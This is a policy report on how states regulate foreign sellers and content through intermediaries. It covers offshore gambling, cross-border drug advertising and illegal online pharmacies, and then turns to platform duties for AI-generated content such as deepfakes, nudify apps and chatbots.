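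The American customers kept gambling. E-Commerce Times reported that Sportingbet sold its American business to a private company, Jazette, and that Leisure & Gaming sold its own for $1, which saved it $6 million in closure costs. Both sellers had formally complied with the law, but the sites they sold could keep operating under owners who had less to lose. An industry publisher told InformationWeek, for its article *Online Gambling Gone Wild*, that market figures were much harder to get because the private companies that stayed were less open.

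Vixio's *Unintended Consequences Linger 15 Years After UIGEA Enactment* finds that offshore gambling continued largely without interruption until 15 April 2011, when federal prosecutors shut down PokerStars, Full Tilt and another large poker site. Prosecutors alleged that the companies had disguised players' deposits as payments to invented shops selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls, much as the pill sellers had used false business codes. PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million. It could afford to, and it wanted to do business in countries that license online poker. An operator that did not want to enter those markets could have continued under a new name.

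### Advertisements and the companies that carry them

An unknown casino must attract customers as well as collect their money. It can buy advertisements, pay affiliates or sponsor a football team. The businesses that sell this publicity often have staff and revenue in the customers' country, even when the casino has neither there.

Google and Meta require gambling companies to get approval before they advertise, a process called advertiser certification. In general, the advertiser must show that it holds a licence, or otherwise operates lawfully, in each country it wants to target. This shifts the burden to the advertiser, so the regulator no longer has to find each illegal site.

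Certification works only if the platform recognises gambling advertisements. An illegal casino can describe itself as a puzzle game, show the platform's reviewers a harmless page or advertise through a stolen account. The platform also loses revenue when it turns advertisers away. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal online casinos. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

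Britain's Gambling Commission publishes figures that show how different intermediaries respond. When it finds an unlicensed site, it gives the operator 48 hours to block British customers, down from 14 days. It then writes to the site's registrar and host, and asks Google and Bing to remove the site from British search results (*Illegal online gambling*). The table totals the figures for the six quarters from April 2025 to September 2026 (*Activity to tackle unlicensed gambling and outcomes*).

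| Whom the Commission contacted | Referrals or notices | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 3,143 websites | 2,394 removed from results | 76% |
| Online platforms | 598 items of content | 338 removed | 57% |
| Advertisers and affiliates | 489 notices | 119 sites or advertisements removed | 24% |
| Unlicensed operators | 1,257 notices | 280 sites geoblocked | 22% |
| Registrars and hosts | 918 referrals | 74 sites removed or suspended | 8% |

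These rates are approximate, since a result may follow a referral from an earlier quarter, and the Commission warns that it often uses several measures against the same site. Still, the large companies with British business acted at a much higher rate than the operators, and registrars and hosts had the lowest rate. That low rate seems to conflict with ACMA's report that most of the registrars and hosts it contacted took action, but the two regulators may be dealing with different companies.

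Operators have become less responsive. From April to June 2025, the Commission sent them 145 notices, and they geoblocked 108 sites. From July to September 2026, it sent 546, and they geoblocked 25. As in Australia, the more cooperative operators may already have left. Platforms have also become less responsive, with 39 removals from 110 referrals in the latest quarter.

The Commission referred 7.7 million URLs to search engines in July to September 2026, up from about 148,000 in the previous quarter. This is the most impressive figure in the data, but it is among the least informative. The URLs belonged to 1,835 websites, compared with 366 before, so the number of URLs rose about fiftyfold while the number of sites rose fivefold. A site that disappears from search results also still works for anyone who has the address. Norway's regulator would presumably have started with payments, but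 the Commission sent payment companies just three notices in the whole 18 months and recorded two cases in which a site lost a payment service.

Affiliates can be easier to reach than casinos, because some of them live in the same country as their audience. Norway's regulator, Lotteritilsynet, has prioritized action against Norwegian influencers who promote illegal sites and has stopped several. Norway found it harder to control gambling advertisements on television channels that broadcast to Norwegian viewers from abroad. SBC News (2025) reports that a ban on these advertisements is now fully in force and that the regulator considers it one of its most important preventive measures.

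Australia found that its law against illegal gambling advertisements missed the largest publishers, global social networks, because it counted an online advertisement as published in Australia only if most of the website's users were physically there. The draft reform covered any advertisement that people in Australia could see, and let ACMA order its removal within 24 hours. It gave ACMA similar powers over search links and apps. The law firm JWS's *Changes to Australian gambling advertising laws* (2026) dates the final act to 19 August 2026, and the new advertising rules start in January 2027.

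Italy went further and banned almost all gambling advertising and sponsorship in 2018, including by licensed companies. Its communications regulator has enforced the ban against platforms as well as casinos, fining Google €750,000 in 2022 over gambling videos on YouTube and Meta €5.85 million in 2023 over content on Facebook and Instagram. A platform with European assets cannot ignore such fines, although the larger one equalled only about 25 minutes of Meta's revenue that year. A total ban is simpler to apply than certification because platforms don't have to check advertisers' licences. But it also removes licensed companies' main way of telling customers which sites are legal, so illegal casinos that advertise anyway face no lawful competition for customers' attention.

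Sports sponsorship can put an offshore brand in front of a country's viewers without any advertisement aimed at them. Several English football clubs have worn the names of betting companies whose customers were mostly in Asia. TGP Europe held the British licence behind a number of these brands. It gave up the licence in May 2025 after the Gambling Commission told it to pay £3.3 million and improve its checks if it wanted to keep operating in Britain. The Commission then warned the clubs that their officials could be prosecuted for promoting unlicensed sites that people in Britain could use. The clubs could not move abroad, so they had to check whether their sponsors' geoblocking worked. Premier League clubs also agreed to remove gambling sponsors from the front of their shirts from the 2026–27 season, but the agreement still allowed them on sleeves and pitchside boards.

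## Evidence from medicines marketing: ad platforms, pharmacies and spillover

A country that restricts the marketing of medicines faces two problems from abroad. Some foreign advertisements are lawful where they appear and reach its residents only as a side effect, while some foreign pharmacies deliberately sell to its residents in breach of its law. Rules on AI conduct can run into both problems, and measures that work against the pharmacies do little against the advertisements.

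### American drug advertisements in Canada

The United States and New Zealand let drug companies advertise prescription medicines to the public, while nearly all other industrialised countries forbid it. Canada's *Food and Drug Regulations* allow advertisements to the public to give only a prescription drug's name, price and quantity. Mintzes, Morgan and Wright (2009) explain in *Twelve Years' Experience with Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs in Canada* that since 2000 the health department has read this rule as allowing "reminder" advertisements, which name a drug without saying what it treats. But English-speaking Canadians watch a lot of American television, where an advertisement can name both the drug and the disease. From 1995 to 2006, companies spent on average 24 times as much per person on drug advertising in the United States as in Canada.

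Law, Majumdar and Soumerai (2008), in *Effect of illicit direct to consumer advertising*, used the language difference within Canada to test whether American advertisements affected Canadian prescriptions. Foreign channels made up about 30% of English-speaking Canadians' television viewing, but less than 5% of French speakers'. If the advertisements had an effect, prescriptions should have risen in the eight mainly English-speaking provinces compared with Quebec.

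The researchers estimated monthly prescriptions from 2002 to 2006 using records from about 2,700 pharmacies, roughly a third of those in Canada. They tested whether the gap between the two groups jumped or changed direction once an American campaign began. Permanent differences between the provinces could not cause such a jump. Three drugs qualified because each was already on sale in Canada, had no brand-name advertising on Canadian television and became the subject of an American campaign between 2003 and 2005.

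| Drug | Condition | US advertising to 2006 | Immediate change in monthly prescriptions per 10,000 people, relative to Quebec (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etanercept (Enbrel) | Rheumatoid arthritis | $194 million | −0.18 (−0.39 to 0.04) |
| Mometasone (Nasonex) | Nasal allergies | $235 million | −3.61 (−10.51 to 3.29) |
| Tegaserod (Zelnorm) | Irritable bowel syndrome with constipation | $314 million | +0.56 (0.37 to 0.76) |

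Only the change for tegaserod was statistically significant. Prescriptions rose by 42% in the first month, or about 1,300 more a month among some 23 million people. Within two years the gap had closed, although the advertisements continued. Prescriptions under Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, rose by 56% and then returned to their earlier trend at about the time the gap closed. The drug later left the market in both countries because of concerns about heart problems.

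Law and colleagues suggest some reasons for the mixed results. Tegaserod was the only drug approved in Canada for its condition, while the other two had competitors. Patients also needed a specialist to get etanercept. Tegaserod helped only about one patient in 17, so many people who asked for it probably stopped taking it.

Three drugs are too few to show how often advertising spills over, and the interval for mometasone is too wide to rule out a modest effect. The study also cannot show what Canada's ban achieved, because the ban covered Quebec and the other provinces alike. But it is good evidence that advertisements meant for one country can change what people do, at least for a while, in a country that forbids them.

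### Content that is lawful where it is made

Novartis, which made tegaserod, bought time on American networks to reach American patients, as American law allowed, and the channels happened to reach Canada. It was not an offshore seller evading Canadian law. Canadian regulators could easily have fined Novartis, which had a business in Canada, but they had no grounds to fine it for the American campaign. To keep Canadians from seeing the advertisements, the company would have had to give up much of that campaign, so C, the cost of complying in the deterrence condition, would have been enormous.

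Canada could still act on the businesses that carried the channels and on the doctors who wrote the prescriptions. Otherwise, what its residents saw depended on American policy, and it still does. According to Cassels' *FDA Tightens Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising in the US* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent drug advertisers more than 100 cease-and-desist letters and thousands of warnings in September 2025. If American advertisers become more candid about risks, Canadians who see their advertisements on television or social media will benefit too. Canadians may also see more of these advertisements. PPC Land's *Pharma TV spend jumps 53% after FDA crackdown on deceptive drug ads* reports that increase for the six months from October 2025, compared with the same months a year earlier. The rise does not mean that the letters failed, because they concerned misleading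 content rather than the amount of advertising.

Some AI content will resemble the tegaserod advertisements more than a rogue pharmacy. Suppose an American campaign group lawfully posts an unlabelled synthetic video for American voters, and Europeans see it too. A European fine on the group would in effect regulate an American election campaign, and the group would have little reason to pay. A platform could instead add a label for European viewers only, which is much easier than changing a live television channel for one country.

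### Google's $500 million forfeiture

Canadian pharmacies caused the opposite problem for the United States. Brand-name drugs were much cheaper in Canada, so many older Americans ordered them by post. In the year to June 2005, 278 pharmacies that were Canadian, or appeared to be, sold Americans drugs worth C$507 million at manufacturers' prices. These imports were almost always illegal under American law. Many of the pharmacies found customers through Google search ads.

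In August 2011, Google agreed to forfeit $500 million. Prosecutors argued that it had knowingly helped pharmacies abroad ship prescription drugs to American consumers. They said such shipments typically broke the food and drug law, and also the controlled substances law if the drugs were ones such as strong painkillers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*, Google knew by 2003 that shipping prescription drugs from Canada to American consumers was generally illegal. It blocked pharmacies in other countries from advertising to Americans but let Canadian ones continue. It also knew that many of the Canadian pharmacies supplied drugs after an online consultation instead of a doctor's prescription, and its staff helped some of them improve their advertisements and websites until 2009.

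Investigators got much of this evidence by luck. The main suspect in an unrelated fraud case had fled to Mexico, where he began selling drugs through Google advertisements. After his arrest he described how he did it, and officials set up undercover sites to advertise illegal drug sales the same way.

No court tested the legal theory, because Google signed an agreement that spared it from prosecution. Koustas and Fleder (2011), in *Google to pay $500 Million Regarding Pharmacy Advertising; What is Next?*, infer that prosecutors had threatened criminal charges, possibly against executives as well. They point out that Google paid far more than it had earned from the advertisements. The payment also covered the pharmacies' revenue from American customers, which the government would have struggled to collect from them in Canada. But the case depended on evidence that Google knew about the illegal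 sales and helped the sellers, so a platform that had merely failed to notice the sales would have been harder to pursue.

### Pharmacy certification and its effect on clicks

Google had already been checking its pharmacy advertisers through PharmacyChecker, a private company that approved both foreign and American pharmacies. In July 2009, the FDA found that some advertisers lacked PharmacyChecker's approval. From February 2010, with the investigation under way, Google accepted advertisements aimed at Americans only from pharmacies certified by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP). Microsoft and Yahoo adopted the same rule in June 2010. The NABP's programme was very selective, included site visits and did not certify Canadian pharmacies. It had certified only 30 online pharmacies by February 2012, but Google also began to use LegitScript, a checking company that the NABP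 endorsed and that approved more sites. Orrick's *Google's $500 Million Pharmaceutical Advertising Settlement* (2011) explains that the settlement then obliged Google to keep requiring certification and to improve its screening.

Chesnes, Dai and Jin (2014), in *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search*, measured what happened to the excluded pharmacies, using estimates of American clicks on five search engines from September 2008 to September 2012. The table gives average monthly clicks per site before the ban and after the settlement.

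| Pharmacy sites | Clicks on advertisements | Clicks on ordinary results | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified only by PharmacyChecker or a Canadian trade body (25 sites) | 6,531 → 2 | 1,823 → 4,824 | 8,354 → 4,826 | −42% |
| Uncertified (135 sites) | 697 → 22 | 670 → 497 | 1,367 → 519 | −62% |

Clicks on these pharmacies' advertisements almost disappeared. But the sites with some other certification made up nearly half of the loss through ordinary search results, which the ban did not cover. Compared with similar health websites, only these sites had a significant rise in clicks from ordinary results. The number of uncertified sites that received any clicks fell from 135 to 70. Americans also searched more often for the names of the certifying bodies, so some had probably become warier of unknown pharmacies.

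These figures cover visits from search engines, not sales. A customer who had bookmarked a pharmacy could keep ordering without appearing in the data. Still, a 42% or 62% fall is a large effect for a measure that needed no cooperation from any foreign seller or government.

The ban made it harder to find cheap, apparently genuine medicine as well as fakes. Chesnes and colleagues describe earlier test purchases of five popular brand-name drugs. Every sample from sites with a certification other than NABP's was authentic, and these samples were 49% cheaper than those from NABP-certified sites. Eight samples from uncertified sites failed testing.

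### Hacked websites in the search results

Illegal pharmacies could also reach the ordinary search results by breaking into other people's websites. *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, by Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, describes the method. An attacker finds a site that ranks well, such as a university's, and adds code to it. The code shows search engines a page full of drug names and links, which raises the page's rank for drug searches. Someone who clicks on the page after searching for a drug is sent to a pharmacy instead. Anyone else, including the site's owner, sees the normal page, so the infections were hard to notice, and half of them lasted more than 46 days.

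On most days from April 2010 to February 2011, the researchers ran 218 drug searches on Google. About a third of the results were hacked pages that redirected to pharmacies. Only nine legitimate pharmacies appeared in the results over the first six months. The researchers estimated that these redirects produced more illegal drug sales than email spam did, and many of the pharmacies seemed to have moved away from spam.

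The data cannot show whether Google's advertising ban caused the hacking, because they begin two months after the ban. The searches also used phrases that the hackers were promoting, such as "cialis without prescription", so they overstate how often an ordinary patient would have seen hacked results. A later paper by the same researchers, *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, describes unlicensed pharmacies that pay for hacked traffic as lacking access to search advertisements, which is consistent with displacement. The technique has lasted, and Fittler (2022), which studied it in Google results across Europe, describes it as the most frequently used one in the illegal online medicines trade.

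### Warning letters, seizures and domain suspension

Regulators also act against the pharmacies directly. The cheapest way is to send warning letters, as the FDA did to 22 website operators in November 2009. A letter can frighten an American pharmacist who could lose a licence, but an anonymous seller abroad can ignore it. Nobody seems to have measured how such letters affect foreign pharmacies' sales.

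Seizures at least remove some medicine from the market. Since 2008, Interpol has coordinated Operation Pangea, an annual campaign in which customs and police forces search for illegal medicines at the same time. For the 2025 operation, it reported that 90 countries seized 50.4 million doses worth $65 million and shut down about 13,000 websites, social media pages and bots. Like Australia's counts of blocked gambling sites, these totals do not measure how much of the trade continued. The $65 million is much less than the C$507 million that Americans alone spent on drugs from pharmacies that appeared to be Canadian twenty years earlier, though the goods and prices differ.

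Registrars can suspend a pharmacy's domain name, and LegitScript helps them identify illegal pharmacies. But a pharmacy can replace a lost name as easily as the spammers did. Of 136 online pharmacies that researchers followed for four years, 67 were still accessible at the end. Some of the others may have reopened under new names. Suspension does not seem to have cleared the market. In November 2016, LegitScript estimated that at least 30,000 internet pharmacies were selling prescription drugs and that 96% of the active sites failed its standards.

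Suspension might work better against the intermediate sites that connect hacked pages to pharmacies. Leontiadis and colleagues found more than 7,000 infected websites but only a few hundred pharmacies behind them, and a few groups of intermediate sites linked many of those pharmacies. Removing an intermediate site could cut off traffic to many pharmacies, though only until the operators set up another.

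### Weight-loss drugs

Demand for the new weight-loss injections has tested all these measures again. The best known, Wegovy and Ozempic, contain semaglutide. They are expensive, need a prescription, and were in short supply for some time.

Certifying advertisers had not kept illegal pharmacies out of ordinary search results. *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers*, published in 2024, found more than 300 links to online pharmacies, of which 134 led to 59 illegal ones. Their 30 most popular domains had over 4.7 million visits from July to September 2023. The researchers ordered from six sellers. Three took the money and sent nothing, and the other three sent substandard, falsified products. The FDA later sent warning letters to two of the six.

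*Safety and Risk Assessment of No-Prescription Online Semaglutide Purchases*, a report on the same test purchases, lists an American location for one of these sellers, which took payment only through PayPal. PayPal, an American company, could have cut off that seller's payments without foreign help.

Domestic companies with a reputation and a licence to protect have been fairly easy to correct. In July 2026, Britain's medicines regulator acted on complaints that Tesco Pharmacy, part of the country's largest supermarket chain, was promoting prescription-only weight-loss drugs to the public. Tesco amended its advertising (Krol, *Regulator takes action against Tesco weight-loss advertising*, 2026). In October the Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's own regulator, banned six more advertisements for such drugs. The title of More About Advertising's *Weight loss drugs are popping up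 faster than the ASA can handle* (2026) suggests that the authority cannot keep up with new ones.

Local sellers are harder to control where the law is unclear. American pharmacies may make their own versions of a drug in some circumstances, a practice called compounding. The FDA does not approve compounded drugs. *Global Rise of Compounded Weight-Loss Medicines* describes a continuing legal dispute between the FDA and these pharmacies. In an opinion column, *It's alarmingly easy to get obesity drugs online*, Jarvis (2026) reports that the grey market in compounded weight-loss drugs has persisted. Jurisdiction is not the obstacle in these cases, because the FDA can visit the pharmacies.

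Unlicensed sellers seem to be doing well. *Unapproved obesity drug spawns a black market frenzy* (Reed, 2026) describes a trade in an Eli Lilly drug that the company had not yet submitted to the FDA for review. *Social media, anonymous websites drive Nigeria's poorly regulated weight-loss injection market* (Ileyemi, 2026) reports that social media and anonymous websites drive the market for weight-loss injections in Nigeria. Entertainment blogs and ordinary users republished one post about a drug, and people discussed the drug's cost in the comments.

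Advertiser certification doesn't cover posts like these, because someone who posts about an injection has not bought an advertisement. A platform would have to find and remove the posts, and it may struggle to tell a sales pitch from a patient's story. Even lawful publicity can create demand that sellers elsewhere meet. Cassels notes that reminder advertisements and social media have made the weight-loss drugs well known in Canada.

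Other governments have targeted people within their jurisdiction. In July 2026 the United Arab Emirates took action against 71 sources of unapproved slimming products and 14 influencers (Rasheed, *UAE cracks down on unapproved peptide weight-loss drugs*). South Korea began a crackdown in November on illegal online sales, brokering and advertising. It extends to people who resell, or even give away, drugs they brought in for their own treatment (Park, 2026, *Korea cracks down on illegal online sales of GLP-1 obesity drugs*). Travellers had recently gained the right to bring in up to three months' supply, so ordinary residents could now be the final suppliers of drugs from abroad. The Korean campaign is too new to judge, and the Emirati totals, like Pangea's, count only official actions.

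### What a medicine has that AI content lacks

Even an anonymous foreign pharmacy has to send its customer a parcel, which customs officers can seize and a laboratory can test. A fake nude or a chatbot's reply arrives over an encrypted connection with no border inspection. An investigator can still make a test request, but stopping one delivery does not reduce the seller's stock.

A prescription drug should also pass through a doctor who could refuse it, but this check is weaker than it looks. In a Canadian survey cited by Law and colleagues, family doctors granted nearly three quarters of patients' requests for specific drugs. A 2026 study of 49 websites, reported in HealthDay's *GLP-1 “Secret Shopper” Study Finds Gaps in Online Prescribing*, suggests customers can get weight-loss drugs with surprisingly little medical oversight. Still, a prescriber is an identifiable professional whom a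 regulator can discipline, and nobody comparable reviews a person's request to an image generator.

The licence probably matters most for an advertising platform. Google could refuse every pharmacy that was not on a list, so it did not have to judge each pharmacy's medicines. No such list exists for most AI services. A companion chatbot generally needs no permission to operate, so a platform that wants to exclude unlawful ones has to test them itself or wait for a regulator to name them.

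Governments could create a certificate for AI apps, and platforms could require it from advertisers. Keeping the certificate up to date would take a lot of work, since a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight. Requiring it could also shut out honest small developers who cannot afford the process, much as the NABP's rule shut out foreign pharmacies whose cheaper drugs had passed every test.

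## Duties on platforms that carry AI content

A social network can remove a fake nude or label a synthetic video without knowing who made it, so a state can regulate the network instead of the author. Because large networks usually have staff, advertisers and money in the countries they serve, a state is much more likely to collect a fine from them than from an anonymous author abroad.

Some laws give regulators someone local to hold responsible. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform with no office in the EU to appoint a legal representative there, whom the authorities can hold liable. India requires large social networks to employ a compliance officer who lives in India.

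Platform duties still work only if the state can reach the platform. 4chan, which hosts other people's posts, refused to comply with British law. Platform duties also don't cover content that people make and view on the AI company's own site.

Governments have designed these duties in three main ways.

| Design | Law | What triggers the duty | Timing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal after notice | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | A valid request from the person shown | 48 hours | Up to $53,088 per violation |
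| Risk assessment and mitigation | EU Digital Services Act | Having 45 million monthly users in the EU | Every year, and before risky new features | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | UK Online Safety Act | Letting users share content, with links to the UK | Before any significant change to the service | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Detection and labelling | China's labelling measures | An upload | When the platform publishes it | Set by other laws |
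| Detection and labelling | India's 2026 rules | An upload to a large social network | Before publication | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |

### Removal within 48 hours

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Prosecutors can use this part of the law only against people they can identify and arrest. The part on platforms, which took effect on 19 May 2026, does not have that limit.

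Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on an image-sharing site. She sends the site a signed request with the image's location, a good-faith statement that she did not consent, and her contact details. The site then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies. She does not need to know whether the person who posted it lives in the United States or abroad. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, tells platforms in its business guidance that she does not need an account or a list of the copies either.

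The duty covers only "identical" copies, so if somebody crops the picture or generates a similar one, the person depicted may have to send another request. The FTC suggests that platforms use hashing, which turns a file into a short code that software can use to recognise copies, and that they share these codes with other platforms, but the Act does not require this.

The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes two further questions that courts may have to settle. The Act's criminal part mentions both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the part on platforms mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A court could therefore decide that platforms need not remove deepfakes, although the Act's definitions suggest that a forgery is one kind of depiction. The Act also does not specify how it fits with platforms' existing protection under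 Section 230.

The FTC has taken the broader view that deepfakes are covered, in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) and elsewhere. It reminded 15 large technology companies of their duties, and on 20 May it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, according to an FTC announcement (2026). In the letters, the FTC complained that these companies gave victims no way to request removal. It asked each recipient to reply within 48 hours with a plan to comply, according to its template (2026).

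The theory behind those letters may be hard to prove. The Act covers sites that mainly host users' content or that regularly publish or host intimate images without consent. If a nudify site only sends a picture to the customer who ordered it, a court may doubt that the site has published anything. The victim probably doesn't know the picture exists, so she can't ask for its removal. And if the site is abroad, the FTC has the same trouble collecting a penalty as Ofcom does.

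In September the agency was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by early December 2026. The threat is more serious for a large American platform than for the nudify sites, because ignoring 1,000 valid requests could cost the platform $53 million.

Britain adopted a similar duty in its Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. Platforms will have to remove intimate images within 48 hours and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) adds that individuals can face criminal liability if they fail to comply.

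### Assessing risks in advance

When removal depends on notice, it can start only after a victim has found the image. The DSA and the Online Safety Act also require platforms to assess the risk of harm beforehand.

Under the DSA, a very large platform must assess each year how its service could spread illegal content or harm elections, children and fundamental rights, among other things. It must then take reasonable and proportionate measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit. Marking deepfakes prominently is one measure the law lists, but a platform may choose others. Smaller platforms don't have these duties, though they must act on notices about illegal content.

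The Online Safety Act also applies its risk duties to small services. A service must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering the worst kinds, and quickly remove any illegal content it learns about. It must also update its assessment before making a significant change. Ofcom's investigation of X covers whether the company did so before it introduced or modified Grok, as Katten explains. A regulator can therefore penalise a careless launch even if the platform later removes every reported image.

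The disadvantage is that "reasonable" and "proportionate" leave a lot of room for dispute. An official can check whether an image disappeared within 48 hours, but to show that a platform underestimated a risk, she needs its internal documents, and the platform must have a chance to respond. Ofcom (2026) warned that such investigations typically take months.

### The €120 million fine on X

The European Commission's case against X shows how long this can take, and what a large carrier does when it loses. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches:

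- X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about whether it had verified an account. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, notes that anyone could buy one without any check by X.
- Its public archive of advertisements was unreliable and left out required information.
- It obstructed researchers who wanted public data, partly by forbidding them to collect it automatically.

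None of these breaches concerned AI content. A wider investigation into illegal content and manipulation on X was still open when the Commission imposed the fine.

X could pay the fine or provide a financial guarantee while it appealed. It met the deadline, but reports disagree about which it did. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported on 19 March that a Commission spokesman had confirmed payment. The same day, Sumsub's *EU Confirms Elon Musk’s X Cooperated in €120m Fine* (2026) said X had done one or the other. Eleven days later, Alaphilippe (2026) complained in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission would not say which. He runs EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, and thought the Commission was too timid to advertise its success.

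In March, X also offered to alter its verification system in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). By July it had replaced the word "verified" with "premium", as The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports. X's remaining promises, described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), are to improve its advertising archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it.

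The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged this plan insufficient, largely because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan anyway. X has until January 2027 to carry it out, more than three years after the case began.

X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support them, and the Commission said it was "ready to defend" the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) quotes an American official complaining that the Commission was trying to reach companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That description doesn't fit X very well, because the Commission had addressed its demands to X's company in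 Ireland, according to heise online's *X concedes on initial EU demands*.

X objected to the law as strongly as 4chan did and had the American government on its side, yet it dealt with the fine and began to change. The obvious difference is that X has a company and business in the EU that it wants to keep. But the changes so far have required little of X, and it might resist harder if the Commission demanded something that would drive away many users.

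### Detecting and labelling AI content

China's labelling measures make platforms look for AI content themselves. Since September 2025, a platform must check the metadata (information stored inside a file) of what users upload. What it does next depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform adds a visible label that says so.
- If the metadata contains no such mark but the user declares that AI made the content, the label says that it may be AI-generated.
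- If neither the metadata nor the user identifies it but the platform detects signs of AI, the label says that it is suspected to be AI-generated.

The measures also require Chinese AI companies to put the mark in the metadata, so the first rule works best for content made in China. A foreign generator may not have added a mark in the required format, and a user who wants to deceive people won't declare that the content is AI-generated. For much foreign content, the platform therefore has to rely on detection, the least certain method. Metadata can also be lost before content reaches the platform. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI video to a laptop and uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata many services rely on.

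The Chinese measures set no fines of their own but refer to penalties in other laws. In February 2026, China's internet regulator said platforms had acted against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content. Like the counts of blocked gambling sites, this number doesn't show how much unlabelled content remained.

India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label synthetic content prominently. The rules exempt routine editing, such as colour correction. They also shortened the time to obey a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three, and the time to act on a complaint about intimate images from 24 hours to two.

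A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection that stops Indian courts from holding it responsible for users' posts. Losing this protection could be worse than a fine, because the platform would face lawsuits and prosecutions over content it had never seen. That risk also gives the platform a strong reason to obey a doubtful order.

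### Chatbots without an audience

These laws were mostly written for services where one person posts something and another sees it, so they do not always cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time. In the Grok case, the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content covered what people shared on X, but not the creation of images by the standalone version of Grok. For that version, Ofcom could only consider whether it needed age checks for pornography.

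Writing for the British government, Hanson and Levitt (2026) acknowledge in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI. The two ministers proposed a power to bring unregulated AI services under the Act by regulation. The House of Lords went further on 18 March 2026 and voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reports, but the government preferred regulation.

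The Crime and Policing Act amended section 216 of the Online Safety Act to give ministers the power they wanted, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The power can apply to any internet service capable of producing AI content, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains. But it creates no duties for chatbots until ministers make the regulations, and it covers only illegal content and the use of AI to commit crimes. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron objected that it does not define a chatbot or address harms to children. For instance, a chatbot that makes a lonely 13-year-old dependent on it may not break any criminal law.

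Regulations could give Ofcom authority over the chatbot's provider, but they can't put a platform between the provider and the user. If the provider is a small company abroad, Ofcom will still need help from an intermediary, such as an app store.

### Nudify advertisements on Meta

Most nudify services have their own websites, but many have advertised on Facebook and Instagram to find customers. Meta, which owns both platforms, forbids these advertisements but earns money from any it fails to catch.

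In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind a group of nudify apps called CrushAI. Meta said the company had kept evading its ad review even after Meta repeatedly removed its ads. Mantzarlis had reported in his newsletter, *Faked Up*, that CrushAI ran more than 8,000 ads on Meta's services in the first two weeks of 2025, and that its sites got about 90% of their traffic from Facebook and Instagram. CrushAI used dozens of advertiser accounts and kept changing domain names, though many of the accounts had the same misspelt name, "Eraser Annyone's Clothes", followed by a number.

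If that traffic estimate is right, the apps depended heavily on one American company, and losing access to it would have hurt them more than almost any fine. But Meta had failed to keep them out. A banned advertiser could open another account, much as the pill sellers opened accounts at new banks, and a new advertiser account was probably far easier to get than a new bank account.

Meta sued the company in Hong Kong, where it was based, to stop it from advertising on Meta's services. As a private claimant, Meta had an advantage over a regulator, because its claim avoided the rule against enforcing foreign penalties. But an order against one company does not bind a new one with different directors, and it stops only the advertising, so the apps could continue.

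Meta also announced that it had built technology to recognise nudify advertisements that contain no nudity, and had given other technology companies more than 3,800 web addresses of nudify services since March. Sharing addresses makes it harder for a banned advertiser to move to another platform. But shortly before the lawsuit, CBS News had found hundreds of nudify advertisements on Meta's services that the earlier filters had missed.

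How hard a platform works to block harmful advertisements depends partly on money. Internal documents reported by Reuters in November 2025 showed that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. A lower threshold would catch more fraudsters, but Meta would also lose revenue from honest advertisers banned by mistake. A law that fined Meta for each nudify advertisement would give it a financial reason to block more of them.

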